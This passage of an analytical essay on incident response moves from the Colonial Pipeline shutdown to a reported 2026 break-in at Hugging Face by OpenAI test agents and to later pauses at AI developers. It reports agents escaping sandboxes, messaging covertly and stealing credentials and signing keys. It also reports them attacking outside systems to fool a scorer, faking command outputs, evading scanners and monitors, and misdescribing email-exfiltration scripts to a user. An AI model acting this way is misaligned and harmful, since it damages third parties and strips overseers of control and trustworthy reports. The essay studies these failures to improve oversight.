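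This calculation leaves out deaths and injuries, and it treats every lost day alike, although a closure does more harm once airports and filling stations have used up their stocks. Both simplifications make the threshold too high. The supervisor also wasn't choosing a closure of five and a half days that morning. Stopping for half a day to investigate would meet the 1% standard if sabotage could close the pipeline for 50 days, which is easier to believe.

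The closure lasted much longer than that, and fear for the controls doesn't fully explain why. Blount told senators that his staff had discussed running the whole system by hand but concluded that repairing the office systems they depended on would be quicker. CNN reported at the time, citing people briefed on the matter, that Colonial had stopped partly because the attack had disabled its billing system, while Blount testified that the company stopped to contain the attack. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company may stop for safety and then find that it can't restart without its office computers.

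Better separation of the two networks could therefore have helped in two ways. If the supervisor had known that nothing could pass from the office network to the controls, there would have been little reason to shut down the pipeline. And if the control network could have run without the office network, Colonial could have cut the link between them and kept pumping. But according to Senator Rob Portman, disconnecting the operational systems made the pipeline unusable. Colonial had no fallback like restricting the agent while dispatchers phone the carriers, so even its mildest way of containing the attack was extremely expensive.

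The US government came to a similar view. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, told major operators to separate their networks so that either could keep working safely if an attacker compromised the other. In May 2022, the pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, proposed penalties of nearly $1 million against Colonial. It argued that the company had not prepared properly for manual operation and that this had made the fuel shortages worse.

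Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* objected to the penalty, questioning whether forcing an operator to run a pipeline by hand would serve safety when the operator would rather assess the situation first. It also warned that such penalties could complicate the decision to shut down. This concern has some merit, because a supervisor who expects a fine for the consequences may hesitate before stopping the pipeline. Regulators can reduce the problem by penalising poor preparation whether or not an attack follows, and by not penalising the decision to shut down during an attack.

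Separating the pipeline's systems from the office's also has limits. Colonial carries fuel that belongs to other companies, so it has to track whose fuel is where, and some of that information must pass between the pipeline and the office. An operator could send it through a one-way link or keep a spare copy of the records. But a supervisor who had just found a ransom note would still need good reason to believe the barrier had held, and wouldn't have much if nobody had tested it recently.

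### Cutting an intruder off or watching first

NIST's main guidance on such incidents is Special Publication 800-61. The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases. An organisation prepares, detects and analyses an incident, then contains it, removes the cause and recovers, and finally reviews what happened. Revision 3, published in April 2025, replaces this cycle with the six functions of NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework:

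| Function | What it involves in an incident |
|---|---|
| Govern | Deciding in advance who may take which decisions |
| Identify | Knowing what systems the organisation has, and which matter most |
| Protect | Limiting what an attacker could reach or damage |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks |
| Respond | Establishing what happened, preserving evidence, containing the incident and removing its cause |
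| Recover | Restoring systems, after checking that the backups are sound |

Govern, Identify and Protect are mostly preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incident itself. Lessons feed into all six functions as soon as anyone learns them. NIST made this change partly because attacks have become frequent and recovery can take weeks or months. Colonial, for example, was still restoring seven finance systems a month after the ransom note. An organisation that waits for the final review before applying lessons may be attacked again first.

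Revision 3 leaves most practical detail to other publications because methods change too quickly. The 2012 edition gives more guidance on whether to cut an intruder off at once, advising organisations to weigh the possible damage, the need for evidence, the need to keep services running, and how long containment would take and how well it would work. It warns against letting an intruder carry on under observation, since the intruder may reach more systems and the organisation may be liable if they attack someone else from its machines. It allows a team, after taking legal advice, to divert the intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no real harm.

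Cutting an intruder off can also backfire. NIST gives the example of a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine and destroys the data on its host if the contact fails. An intruder who notices the response may switch to another entry point that the defenders haven't found. In September 2020, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly warned for this reason against blocking an intruder's servers or resetting passwords too early.

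Suppose an intruder has five ways back into a network. If the team acts today, it has a 60% chance of having found each one. If these chances are independent, it has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of having found all five. After a week of watching, the chance for each rises to 95%, and the chance of finding all five rises to 77%. If a failed clean-up costs $10 million, waiting the week saves about $7 million on average, so it is worthwhile if the intruder would do less than $7 million of extra harm in that time. The same reasoning applies to intrusions by AI agents, such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

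Watching an intruder before removing them can make sense, since a spy who has been reading an agency's email for nine months may do little extra harm in one more. But watching works best while the intruder doesn't know about it, and FireEye had publicly disclosed the backdoor on the day of CISA's order, so agencies had little secrecy left to protect by keeping Orion connected. CISA had them close that known route immediately, and later had the worst-affected agencies find out what other access the intruders had before trying to remove them.

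Colonial had even less to gain from watching its attackers. DarkSide had taken nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then revealed itself with a ransom note. Nobody knew what the group would do to the pumps and valves if it reached them.

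## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May, but some of the signs were hard to interpret. Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software, so an alert about hacking could easily look like part of the test.

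OpenAI was testing these systems internally. According to its technical report on the incident, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, but these copies ran without the usual safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. OpenAI says that in later experiments, the instructions and software it gives customers made the models over 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure during the test.

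### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes and gave them an internal server for fetching software packages. By 26 May, agents in training runs had reached the internet through that server, though they shouldn't have been online, and were leaving one another messages on it. An internal team noticed both at around the same time, but OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it.

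OpenAI continued training, and on 11 June it began work on a "highly persistent" model that could reach the same server and the messages on it, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which a software developer compiled from a talk the company gave in August. OpenAI later examined one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the more serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during the run. Agents that succeeded by breaking the rules earned rewards, which reinforced the behaviour. Delay therefore let the fault become part of the next model, a harm that doesn't arise with a rocket or a pipeline.

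On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. They seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before.

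The staff already had good evidence that the agents were compromised, but they couldn't know whether this would lead to serious harm. They may have reasoned that agents in a hacking test will try to hack things, and that the damage had so far stayed inside the company.

A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI should have paused the run on 27 June anyway. It paused such tests for about two days in early July, so a fair guess is that this pause would also have lost two days. After the break-in, OpenAI lost two weeks of reinforcement-learning training on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Counting only those days, the pause was worthwhile if it had more than a 2/14, or 14%, chance of preventing the break-in. The true threshold is lower, because a day of training a flagship model is worth more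 than a day of one test, and because the calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face.

But a pause on 27 June might not have had even that chance of working. OpenAI paused these tests a week later, and the break-in still happened. The earlier pause would have helped only if staff had used it to ask why the agents kept looking for ways out.

### Restarting after the outage

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package server, and it stopped working. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that showed somebody had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had set up an empty replacement server, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July.

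This would have been a competent response to an ordinary server break-in. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. The on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen such messages in May. The people deciding whether to restart therefore lacked information that other employees already had.

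They also restored only part of the system to a known-good state. The new server was clean, but some of the agents that used it came from a model OpenAI had trained while the old server let agents leave messages and access the internet. These agents soon found a new way to leave messages. As with the resets discussed earlier, replacing the server doesn't help much if the fault is in the model.

The size of the restart made another escape more likely. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of them for several days. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a new way out, independently of the others. The chance that none would find one is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With 100 agents, the chance that none would find one is about 90%. A small restart is less likely to expose a hidden weakness, but staff can watch 100 agents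 closely and stop them quickly.

On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. These failures were weak evidence that no route existed. If there was one and each attempt had a 1% chance of finding it, all three would still fail 97% of the time. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

### The intrusion and Hugging Face's response

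The agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control in several groups of machines. By 13 July they had also taken passwords and keys and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't know about the attack during those three days, so it made no decisions about it.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents suddenly stopped, including those coordinating the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but they couldn't identify it. This was the largest interruption to the attack, and it was probably luck, since OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack.

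Hugging Face found the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and asked Modal, a cloud company, to lock them out of a customer's machine on its cloud that they had been using as a base.

On 16 July, the company published Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. It still didn't know which model the agents used, or that they belonged to OpenAI. It had gone ahead anyway with measures that would be sensible against any intruder:

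- It fixed the weaknesses the attacker had used to get in.
- It removed the attacker's access and rebuilt the compromised machines.
- It replaced the credentials it knew the attacker had reached, then began replacing others as a precaution.
- It advised users to replace their own access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.
- It reported the attack to law enforcement and brought in outside investigators.

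Precautionary replacement is worthwhile because logs can miss things. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July, but there may have been others it could not recover. According to an account quoted by the security specialist Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests. But Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data was taken. If an unused key might have been taken, replacing it requires some staff time but makes any stolen copy useless.

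Investigating the break-in was harder than containing it. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attacker's logs, but the commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. A company that expects to need AI for this work should choose and test a model before an incident.

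Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but it couldn't stop them running. Because it didn't know who was responsible, it also couldn't warn the company that could stop them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, or on 16 July by Willison's timeline, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Neither company yet suspected that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

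OpenAI's tests were still running on 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. The company's timeline, in UTC, shows how much happened before anyone stopped the agents:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of them belonging to the monitoring tool itself |
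| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of one of the machines underneath the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |

Five and a half hours is a fast response for a company that has to work out what an alert means, but the agents did their most serious damage to OpenAI's own systems in that time. By 14:43 they could read credentials for the tool that had raised the alert, so the longer OpenAI waited, the less it could trust later evidence. If OpenAI had paused the runs at 12:30 and the alert had been false, it would have lost an afternoon of testing.

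Responders then looked through files the agents had stored in an account with another outside company. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account during its own investigation. Replacing the stolen credentials had protected Hugging Face's systems, and now it also helped to identify the attacker.

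If the two companies had compared these details three days earlier, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the damage of 19 July. But on 17 July OpenAI had a reason to ask about its data and no particular reason to suspect its own agents, although it knew that some of them had taken over a server two weeks before. A company that runs hacking tests could routinely ask the victim of an AI-driven attack whether any of the tester's addresses appear in the logs. Asking takes almost no effort, and the company can do it without suspecting its own agents.

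Once it saw the connection, OpenAI acted much more broadly. On 20 July it:

- blocked ExploitGym from running at all
- initially cut off all outgoing network connections from its research sandboxes
- removed the package server from that environment

It also began rebuilding the compromised machines, database and storage. According to Help Net Security, it shut down the whole service that trained models in these sandboxes, and some of that training resumed later under tighter security.

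### Keys left behind

On 19 July, one group of agents regained administrator access to the package server without having to find a new weakness. They used material that earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone could read, including a signing key, which the server uses to confirm that a credential is genuine.

OpenAI doesn't say when the agents left this material. But the company had switched to an empty server on 6 July, so the material probably came from later activity, perhaps the theft of a signing key on 13 July. If so, the early July clean-up couldn't have removed it. Nobody looked for it after the 13th because the theft had gone unnoticed.

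A system isn't clean until its owner replaces any signing key an intruder holds. With that key, the intruder can make new credentials at any time, even after responders delete their accounts and cancel their passwords. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts on 20 July, which was necessary, but the number of deleted accounts is weak evidence of whether an intruder can return.

The agents that used the leftover key also ran on a different model from the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Any agent that found the key could use it, so shutting down the first model earlier would not have solved the problem. An operator has to clean up what a compromised agent leaves behind, even if that agent will never run again.

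OpenAI eventually removed the package server from the research environment, so it no longer had to prove that every part of the server was clean. Removal is a good option when the company can do without the service. When it can't, responders need to list everything the intruder could have read, replace every key on the list, and then try the old keys to confirm they no longer work.

### The shutdown that missed a model

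By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a model to get output) related to the main research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family that staff had reported shut down six days earlier.

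OpenAI doesn't explain how the checkpoint escaped notice, or what was still running between 23 and 25 July. It describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may be why it was missed. People who search for activity find the busy copies first, and when they see no more activity, they may conclude that they have found every copy.

Silence is weak evidence that a rarely used copy is gone. If someone uses a forgotten copy about once every ten days, at random times, there is a 55% chance that it will do nothing for six days. An operator who initially saw a 50% chance that a copy remained should still put it at about 35% after six quiet days.

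Two separate searches give a better idea of how many copies are missing. Suppose one team checks the records of scheduled computing jobs and finds 50 running copies of a model. Another team, working from network traffic without seeing the first list, finds 40, of which 32 are on the first list. So the first team found 80% of the second team's copies. If it also found 80% of all the copies, there are about 62 in total. The two lists together contain only 58, so about four copies are still running undetected.

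The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same copies, as they probably would with a checkpoint that runs few jobs and sends little traffic. A third list helps if it doesn't depend on activity, such as an inventory of every saved version of the model and every machine with permission to load it. Someone other than the team that did the shutdown should compare the lists, because that team would have to admit its own mistake if a copy was missed.

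A safer approach still is to make forgotten copies stop working without anyone having to find them. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Once that is done, machines should be unable to load an old copy. But a copy already in a machine's memory may keep running until operators restart the machine, so they would need to do that too.

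These precautions take more effort than accepting a report that the work is finished, and for most software they would be excessive. They're worthwhile here because once people believe a shutdown is complete, they restore network connections, send the night shift home and tell the public that the danger is over. The missed checkpoint doesn't seem to have done any harm, but six days would have been a long time to overlook it if the model had been trying to stay running.

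### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that assesses what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

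Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym asks an agent to attack a program through a particular weakness and bring back hidden text, called a flag, as proof. In some tasks, the weakness doesn't allow this. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22% of the 898, that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything. They didn't simply submit them, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the flags. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have passed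 with the flags they already had.

OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for the answers. The two accounts overlap. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and the solutions for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

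The difference would matter to someone trying to contain the agents. Agents trying only to get answers might stop once they have them or find that none exist, while agents trying to influence the scorer have a reason to target the systems that run the test, which belonged to OpenAI. The attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure fit an attempt to influence the scorer better, although the investigators didn't study the events after 13 July.

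The agents generally recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. The operators had told the agents to use only the specified weakness, so giving the same instruction more firmly probably wouldn't have been enough.

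Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had faked. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people, and the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Still, an operator with an hour to decide whether such an agent was sound would be relying partly on records it had learned to alter.

The investigators acknowledge limits to these findings. They couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI's response to the incident was outside their scope, so almost everything the public knows about the decisions of May, June and July comes from OpenAI. A commenter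 on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed the company for setting such restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

### Early signals and the question of negligence

OpenAI says that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". On 3 August, Schneier asked why nobody was charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control, and said that if a Chinese company's model had done the same, it would have caused an international crisis.

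A criminal charge looks difficult, because the relevant law mostly covers people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, even though he didn't want it to do so much damage, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI wanted its agents to reach Hugging Face.

Negligence fits the complaint better, since it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care given what it knew. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that someone is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden was less than the harm it guarded against multiplied by the probability of that harm. The same comparison produces a threshold probability. It also offers some protection against hindsight, because it uses the probability at the time, even if the harm later happened.

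By this test, the decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The staff on call knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended. They didn't need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to stop one test run, which would have caused little disruption. The failure to act on the internet access in late May looks almost as bad, because an escape from a sandbox is a serious warning whatever the agents do next. Schneier wrote before OpenAI had made either episode public, and both strengthen his complaint.

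The restart of 7 July is harder to judge. OpenAI had fixed the weakness it knew about, and it couldn't have known about another that the software's maker hadn't found. But it knew that its agents had just found one such weakness, so it would have been reasonable to expect them to look for another and to restart with fewer agents.

There are two reasons to be careful with this verdict. First, OpenAI has published the warnings that came before a disaster, but not the similar ones that no disaster followed. If the on-call staff had looked into hundreds of strange test runs that spring and all had been harmless, their advice on 27 June would be easier to understand. Second, a pause might have changed nothing, as the one in early July showed. A court would want to know whether more care would have prevented the harm, and that is much harder to prove than that OpenAI should have been more careful.

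One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. OpenAI's most useful response is probably a new rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe monitoring alert about it is false. Under this rule, staff would have been expected to pause the activity on 27 June, because they had confirmed that the alert was real. On 19 July they would have been expected to pause it by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

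OpenAI also says that its new monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but it's much easier to build an alarm for an incident you have already studied. OpenAI doesn't say how often the new system raises false alarms. If there are several a night, staff will be under pressure to find reasons to dismiss them within half an hour.

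## Precautionary pauses at AI developers in 2026

Staff who follow OpenAI's 30-minute rule know when to pause, but they still have to decide how much to stop, for how long, and what would justify restarting. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced these choices several times in 2026.

Much of the work that developers stopped was reinforcement learning, which trains models in environments. An environment is a set of training tasks with its software and scorer. A flawed environment can reward a model for breaking rules, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

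| Pause | Evidence at the time | What stopped | What kept running | Needed before restarting | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | A model built for long tasks got round its sandbox and hid a credential from a scanner | Internal use of that model | Other models | New safeguards that caught considerably more misbehaviour on replay and missed only what OpenAI judged minor | Slower internal research |
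| OpenAI, until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Stronger isolation, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour | Two weeks of that training, and long delays to other research |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached the internet through a configuration error | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Less capable models | Repair of flaws found by attacking agents; no internet access | 11 days |
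| Anthropic, August | Claude models got into real computer systems during tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Released models with normal safeguards | New rules for testers | No figure |
| Anthropic, August | The same incidents | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Lower-risk environments | A detector for escape attempts; manual review of some environments | No figure |
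| UK AI Security Institute, 28 July | Unusual transfers during a test | Its test runs | Unclear | Unclear | Probably small |

### A model tested on its old mistakes

OpenAI's first pause affected a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In May, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then began getting around restrictions during limited, monitored use inside the company.

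In one case, staff told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, a messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked for results on the website GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when its program ran.

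Each step in such a sequence can look harmless, so OpenAI suspended the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI restored limited access because it judged that everything they missed was low-severity.

That judgement looks generous in at least one case. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and only a time-out stopped the command. The replay was also an easy test of the safeguards, because OpenAI had designed them in response to the same failures. Even if the safeguards had caught all of, say, 20 replayed failures, they could still miss up to 14% of failures of the same kind, at 95% confidence, and might miss far more failures of a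 new kind.

An OpenAI employee known as roon, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, wrote that taking down a "well loved system" sacrificed "internal acceleration", the company's use of the model to speed up its own work. But the improvements were narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring still hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools.

### OpenAI's August halt

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a safer way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said the largest planned run was still on hold.

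The break-in was only one of the reasons. On 7 August, OpenAI had said that its next flagship model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had no part in the break-in, so this was evidence about its abilities rather than how it would behave. But a more capable model can do more harm if it misbehaves, so a lower probability of misbehavior is enough to justify a pause.

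OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the pause, partly to test the new safeguards before relying on them in a larger one. It said in September that the pause "did not halt all research". Starting with small runs seems a reasonable way to stage a restart, since they provide evidence and a flaw in one does less damage.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). The post also describes a test, based on the break-in, that gave models the hardest hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

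The safeguards may end up being a bigger burden than the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it monitors. Over a year, that is as much computing as about 73 days of the monitored use, about five times the length of the two-week pause.

### The wider halt in September

OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service couldn't by itself give an agent unauthorised internet access. But 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model got online through a configuration error. The Press Trust of India dated this to 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which is probably a mistake, since OpenAI's 11-day pause ended on 1 October and so began around 20 September.

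This time OpenAI stopped much more, saying in a statement quoted by the Press Trust of India that it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The wide scope made sense because other agents might have been able to use the same sort of error, and stopping only one would have left the rest running behind controls that had just failed.

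The pause became public by 25 September, when OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and US Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. According to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026), the company found no access to SEC accounts or non-public information. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents' visits to government sites, but OpenAI attributes it to the September escape.

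Before ending the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also barred internet access for frontier training, using the offline environments announced in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

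This was a stronger condition than August's, because OpenAI had agents try to defeat the requirements before restarting, rather than only introducing them. Some of the flaws the agents found probably already existed on 28 August, so a similar exercise then might have prevented the second halt.

The September condition still depends on OpenAI's own account. The company says its agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may exist. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier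 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the halt, OpenAI also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during testing because someone had left an outside evaluator's environment connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's disclosure, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic might therefore have learned of the incidents much later if it had relied on victims to report them.

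In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but the institute found no real-world harm and said it had not escaped its sandbox, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

The institute reportedly ended its test runs within an hour of noticing unusual transfers on 28 July. Anthropic's account doesn't give the timing, but if the report is right, the institute acted much faster than OpenAI had on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. The institute probably also had less to lose, because stopping a few tests only delays their results.

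Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says these have resumed under new rules, which require testers to:

- isolate each test from the internet by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation
- let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins
- confirm that every task has a solution
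- tell the model what it should not do, instead of telling it what it cannot do
- monitor every run and end any that goes beyond its permitted scope

The third rule would have removed many of the tasks that preoccupied OpenAI's agents in July. The fourth addresses a problem in Anthropic's incidents. Testers had told Claude it had no internet access, which may have led it to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

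Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a training pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It used the time to build a detector for escape attempts. This required care because a model that loses rewards whenever it is detected may learn to evade the detector instead of avoiding the behaviour. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed human review or an updated detector.

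Two earlier measures were less disruptive. In February, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from a version saved before the behaviour appeared. This restored a known-good state because staff had caught the fault early enough to know which version preceded it.

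In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month while training continued, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. Some flawed environments still stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave as much. This result supports pausing flawed environments quickly, but it doesn't measure how much damage a few of them do in a normal mixture, because the model was trained only on flawed ones.

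### The agent that prepared to copy email

On 17 October, 16 days after OpenAI resumed training, monitoring caught the agent that had switched from working on a fitness document to writing scripts to secretly copy email. In its reasoning, the agent called the hidden recipient "attacker". KIberblick reports that it looked up its original task and saw that the task had nothing to do with email. It then dismissed the mismatch as a quirk of the test environment. Its final message described the extra address as a personal mailbox, so a user who read only that message might have approved the change.

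The agent was clearly no longer doing what its operators wanted, but the scripts were weak evidence of anything worse, such as a hidden aim to steal email. OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training against prompt injection. If so, the model would have seen many examples involving an attacker, and it might use the word "attacker" whether or not it had such an aim.

OpenAI found eight similar cases in the same training run. It removed one suspect dataset but said the data could not be the only cause, because models trained without it had behaved similarly. Removing it was sensible even if the data played no part, provided OpenAI could train against prompt injection in other ways.

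A halt like September's would have been excessive, because the scripts never ran and the monitoring worked. OpenAI would also have struggled to set a condition for restarting. If it had waited until it found the cause, it would still have been waiting when it published its report a month later. It made more sense to stop the affected agents, search other runs for the same behaviour, and check that the monitors would block such a script before it ran.

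OpenAI still had good reason to deal with the fault before releasing a model with it. If the run contained 100,000 attempts at tasks, nine cases would be about one in 11,000. At that rate, a model that customers gave a million tasks a day would do something similar about 90 times a day. A wider pause would have been justified if a script had run undetected, or if the behaviour had appeared in a model customers were already using with their email.

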